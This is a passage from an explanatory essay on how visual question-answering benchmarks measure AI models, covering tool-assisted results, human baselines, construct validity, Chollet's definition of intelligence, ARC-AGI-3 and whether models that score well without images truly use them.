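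These labels are less reliable than the scores because Claude Opus 5 assigned them without the image. It had the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, and had to infer what the tested model had missed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also reports that models tend to fail a given task for the same reason. Some of that agreement may come from the labeller, which read the same question and reference answer for each model that failed the task.

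The researchers then gave four of the models tools for cropping, enlarging and resampling the images and videos, and ran them on 388 of the tasks:

| Model and program | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% |

Tools reduced GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 from 13 points to less than 2. But with tools, the Claude models produced 12 to 14 times as much reasoning as they did without them, while GPT-6 Astra produced about the same amount, so the comparison can't separate the quality of a model from the behavior of the program around it.

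Across the four pairs, the number of failures fell from 944 to 759. The drop was uneven:

| Main cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missing the decisive clue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudging size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misreading which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Taking overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |
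| Misreading motion or the order of events | 83 | 52 |

A closer look helps when the clue is small or brief. In the rugby video, Claude Opus 5 first named the wrong team. With tools, it enlarged the footage from the few seconds after the final whistle, which showed players in white celebrating.

However, enlarging a flat image doesn't add depth. One question is where a hanging light bulb would land, relative to the bald man below it, if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him" on all three attempts. With tools, it measured the positions of the bulb and the man's head in pixels, drew a vertical line through the picture and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It noted that the bulb might be hanging further back but dismissed the idea.

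Success on one test that people find easy doesn't carry over to another. With tools, GPT-5.6 Sol came within about 5 points of adults on BabyVision, but on the Humanity's Sixth Sense tasks it trailed people by about 57 points.

### How researchers get a human score

The human scores in this section come from very different procedures:

| Human score | Who answered | What they answered | Disputed items removed first? |
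|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, 83.3% | Online workers | Ten short answers per question | No |
| BabyVision, 94.1% | 16 adults with degrees | All 388 items each | Yes |
| BabyVision, children | 80 children from one school | 20 items each | Yes |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, 93.1% | 20 annotators | 522 tasks, apparently shared out | Yes |

Removing unclear questions from a benchmark can greatly change the gap between people and models. Suppose a benchmark has 700 clear questions, on which people score 97%, and 300 unclear ones, on which they score 50%. A model scores 50% on both kinds. Overall, people score 83% and the model trails them by 33 points. If the researchers remove the unclear questions, people score 97% and the gap grows to 47 points, although neither the people nor the model has changed.

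Removing unclear questions is still right, because they have no answer to mark against. But the human score of 93.1% then covers only questions that the researchers chose partly because people agree on them, so it doesn't show how often people are right when they draw conclusions from a scene. Nobody reported how people would have done on the 2,944 tasks that the reviewers rejected, many of them for reasons other than disagreement.

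The results also depend on which people are chosen. Adults with degrees and professional annotators probably take more care than the average online worker. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* notes that annotators from similar backgrounds may agree about what a stranger intends or feels without being right, so it treats those scores as agreement with the annotators. This affects the social questions most, but even there GPT-6 Astra trailed people by 43 points, which is too large a gap to blame on the choice of annotators.

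Answer time is the least documented part of these human comparisons. The children had a little over two minutes per BabyVision item. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* describes its questions as ones that people answer quickly and without deliberate reasoning, but it reports no time limit or answer times for its 20 annotators. They were unsure about 63 of the tasks but still got 85.7% of those right, which could reflect good intuition or extra time spent looking again. Showing people each picture for only a few seconds would distinguish between these explanations.

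## What a score can show about intelligence

It takes a further argument to turn a VQA score into a claim about intelligence, and researchers disagree about whether any such argument works.

### "AI complete"

Zitnick and colleagues hoped that tests like theirs would lead to systems that are truly "AI complete". Computer scientists use this term for problems whose solution would mean solving artificial intelligence as a whole. Applied to visual question answering, the idea is that a machine that could answer any question about any image would have to be generally intelligent.

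Their opening example is the sentence "Mary quickly ran away from the growling bear." A person reading it knows that Mary is frightened, that she is probably outdoors, and what may happen if she stops running. None of this is stated in the sentence, but a question about a picture of the scene could depend on any of it.

Answering any question about any image would plausibly require general intelligence. Someone could photograph an exam paper and ask for the answer to question 3, so the task includes every written exam. But the VQA dataset is only a small sample of that task, and a program that could give only the 1,000 most common answers could still do very well on it without being generally intelligent.

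Zitnick and colleagues propose adding new questions as old ones become too easy, to keep a benchmark from being solved without "true AI". This makes scores from different years hard to compare and can make progress look faster than it is. The blogger shash42 gives an example in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* Suppose a model answers 70% of a pool of questions correctly and the benchmark's makers keep only the 30% it got wrong. That model scores 0% on the remaining questions. If models' errors are independent, a new model that is no better will score 70%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the jump is smaller in practice, but some of it remains.

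### Construct validity

Anyone can check a ruler against another ruler, but nobody can check a person's intelligence directly. Psychologists therefore ask whether a test has *construct validity*, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. VQA has *face validity*, because answering questions about pictures looks like something that takes intelligence. The other kinds need evidence:

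| Kind of validity | What must hold | An example for VQA as a test of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover all the important parts of the trait | Some questions require planning or learning something new |
| Predictive | Scores predict performance outside the test | Models with higher scores are better at helping blind people |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same trait | Other intelligence tests rank the models similarly |
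| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other traits | A trivia quiz ranks the models differently |

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are somewhat rough, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

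In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can be a valid test of a general ability such as "visual understanding". Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, including one that holds only carrots, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

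Raji and colleagues mainly discuss ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE's makers chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. In one analysis of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues do not discuss VQA, but its questions have a similarly accidental origin. Online workers wrote questions they thought would stump an imaginary robot, about photographs that happened to be in MS COCO.

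Raji and colleagues still want researchers to use benchmarks for specific, practical tasks, but to study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing errors or removing parts of a system.

Every exam is finite, but it can support a broad claim if success carries over to questions outside it. People trust a driving test that covers only a few streets because those who pass can usually drive on other streets. VQA models' success on a benchmark often hasn't carried over in this way. The model that had nearly mastered CLEVR's generated questions got only about half right when people wrote new questions about the same pictures.

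Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 56 benchmarks of language models' capabilities and safety for convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on all of them and compared the rankings. In general, two reasoning tests did not rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, although they should if reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities.

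In one study of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to answer harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks that used a judge model to mark free answers formed a separate group. The study isn't about VQA, but VQA benchmarks use the same formats, so two of them could rank models similarly partly because both use multiple choice.

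The similar rankings that Desai and colleagues found are a better reason to distrust the names of benchmarks than to believe in a machine version of $g$, or general intelligence. Psychologists use $g$ for the common factor in human test scores, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Large models tend to beat tiny ones at almost everything, and the study did not separate this overall advantage from specific abilities.

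### Buying skill with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill at any fixed task. We can reasonably conclude that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used a general ability to learn it. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a machine, because its developers can give it the skill without that ability, either by building in their own knowledge, as the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or by supplying more training data.

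Chollet's example of the second way is a program that stores situations and the right responses in a table. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and repeats its response. With unlimited examples, such a program could master any video game while understanding almost nothing. The program that borrowed captions from similar photographs worked in much the same way.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the contribution of one task is

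$$\text{expected value of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are the relevant information the system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when the final test differs a lot from the training. If two systems reach the same skill on a task that is equally difficult for both, and one needed a third as much information in total, it counts as three times as intelligent on that task. The full definition averages this measure over many tasks, weighting each by its importance.

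No one can calculate this exactly, because the terms depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which is impossible to compute in general. Chollet also accepts that measuring a system's prior knowledge in full is impractical. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. According to Chollet, an ideal test has tasks that the developers have never seen, allows no practice in advance and lists the knowledge it assumes. VQA came with hundreds of thousands of practice questions and no list of the knowledge needed to answer questions such as whether a man has 20/20 vision.

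*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This doubt seems right, since a doctor who has stopped learning can still make intelligent diagnoses. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. For example, a blind person who asks what is on a label needs the right answer, regardless of how the model produced it.

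The third version of Chollet's test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), uses unfamiliar puzzle games rather than a fixed set of questions. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

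Memory explains part of the gap between the setups. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, while in the standard setup the model has to rely on its own notes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already argued in July that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup.

The best models now learn these games in fewer actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels with the adapted setup. It calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

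In terms of Chollet's formula, counting actions measures experience within a game but not what the model learned before it started. The designers tried to control for that by making the games unlike existing ones. They believe the same precaution failed on the first two versions of the test because developers had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to. They cite Gemini 3, which used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. A test of learning can therefore also become a test of practised skill. One check is whether a model can reuse a rule it has just worked out, which *PotARCin* (2026) tests with closely related versions of the original puzzles.

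### Is general knowledge a shortcut?

A model that has learned that standard refrigerators are about 150 to 180 cm tall can estimate the height of one in a photograph without making the measurement the question was meant to test. Brown and colleagues count this as a shortcut, even though the fact is true. They define shortcuts by their effect rather than their origin, so a pattern is a shortcut if it "renders the visual input redundant for a task designed to measure visual understanding".

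The opposing view is that using expectations is part of seeing well. Zitnick and colleagues listed common sense among the challenges of VQA and wrote that it "may be necessary but not sufficient". People's poor scores without the images support only the claim that common sense is not sufficient, but the researchers clearly wanted a test that rewards knowledge and vision together.

Simple statistics show why a good observer relies on expectations. Suppose objects of some kind have an average size $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and an observer's measurement $m$ from the image has a typical error $\sigma_m$. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

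$$\hat{x} = w\,m + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Take the dishwashers and ceiling lights in VSI-Bench, and suppose that measuring from the video gives a typical error of 10 cm:

| Object | Average size | Typical error without the video | Weight on the measurement | Typical error with the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 90.4 cm | 3.4 cm | 10% | 3.2 cm |
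| Ceiling light | 71.8 cm | 55.8 cm | 97% | 9.8 cm |

Even an ideal observer gets most of its estimate for a dishwasher from memory. Relying on memory is not a mistake here, but it makes dishwashers useless for testing vision, because a model that never uses the image does almost as well. Ceiling lights would be a far better test.

By the same formula, an observer should rely little on expectation when the image is clear, because $\sigma_m$ is then close to zero and nearly all the weight goes to what the observer sees. The models that counted four legs on a clearly drawn five-legged animal failed to give the image enough weight.

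Whether prior knowledge counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. Knowing the usual height of a refrigerator is a shortcut in a test of vision, but it is part of the ability in a test of overall competence, just as a radiologist ought to take a patient's age and symptoms into account. Brown and colleagues' definition allows for this because it covers only tasks meant to measure visual understanding. They found that using a larger language model raises MMMU scores more than providing the images does. This is a problem if MMMU is a test of vision, but less of one if it is a test of university-level knowledge.

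Bean and colleagues suggest a practical compromise for benchmarks that require knowledge they don't aim to measure. Researchers can test the model on that knowledge separately and adjust its score so that the model isn't penalised for a missing fact. The separate test would also show how much of a high score the knowledge could explain.

Some patterns are shortcuts on either view. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, "keyboard" was the right answer every time it was an option. Keyboards are not always closer to the camera, so a model that learns this rule has only learned a pattern in CV-Bench.

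### Two readings of a high blind score

Models can score highly without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues conclude that current tests often cannot distinguish visual understanding from very effective guessing. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus instead takes their results as evidence that the models don't understand images. He says the models are not AGI and predicts that architects, film editors and others whose jobs require visual understanding are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques.

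A blind score on its own supports only the first conclusion. Two models with the same knowledge, one with perfect vision and one with a broken image input, would give the same answers without images and get the same blind score. The score measures how well a model can answer from the text and general knowledge, which is mainly a property of the questions. The text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions is the clearest case, since it had no vision to assess.

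To find out whether models understand images, researchers have to look at how the models perform with the images, and those results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra did far better on Humanity's Sixth Sense with the images and videos than without them, so it must use them, though it still trailed people by a wide margin. Asadi and colleagues removed the questions that any of their three models had answered correctly without the images. With the images, the models got about 70% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right, which would be very hard to do without using them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they did about as badly as random guessing. The MicroVQA result fits Marcus's reading better, although questions about microscopy also require expert knowledge, and the filtering lowers scores.

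*Mirage*'s best evidence for Marcus's view is that the models often failed to notice that there was no image. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of several kinds of medical image, such as a skin photograph or a heart trace, without supplying the image. Its answers leaned towards disease, and melanoma and heart attack were among the common diagnoses. Failing to check for an image is a serious fault in a medical system, but a model could have that fault and still read real images well.

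Training might also teach models to neglect images. A vision-language model usually starts from a language model that is already good at predicting answers from text. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests that this leaves the visual part with little error to learn from, and that models never learn to check for an image because the training data contain no examples with a missing or mismatched image. This hypothesis about training doesn't show how much a finished model neglects the images it is given.

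How a score should be interpreted probably depends on the subject of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains, and the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. A small gain can mean that the text was enough to answer the questions or that the models couldn't use the image. The first explanation is more likely if accuracy is high both with and without the image, and the second is more likely if accuracy is low both times but people do well.
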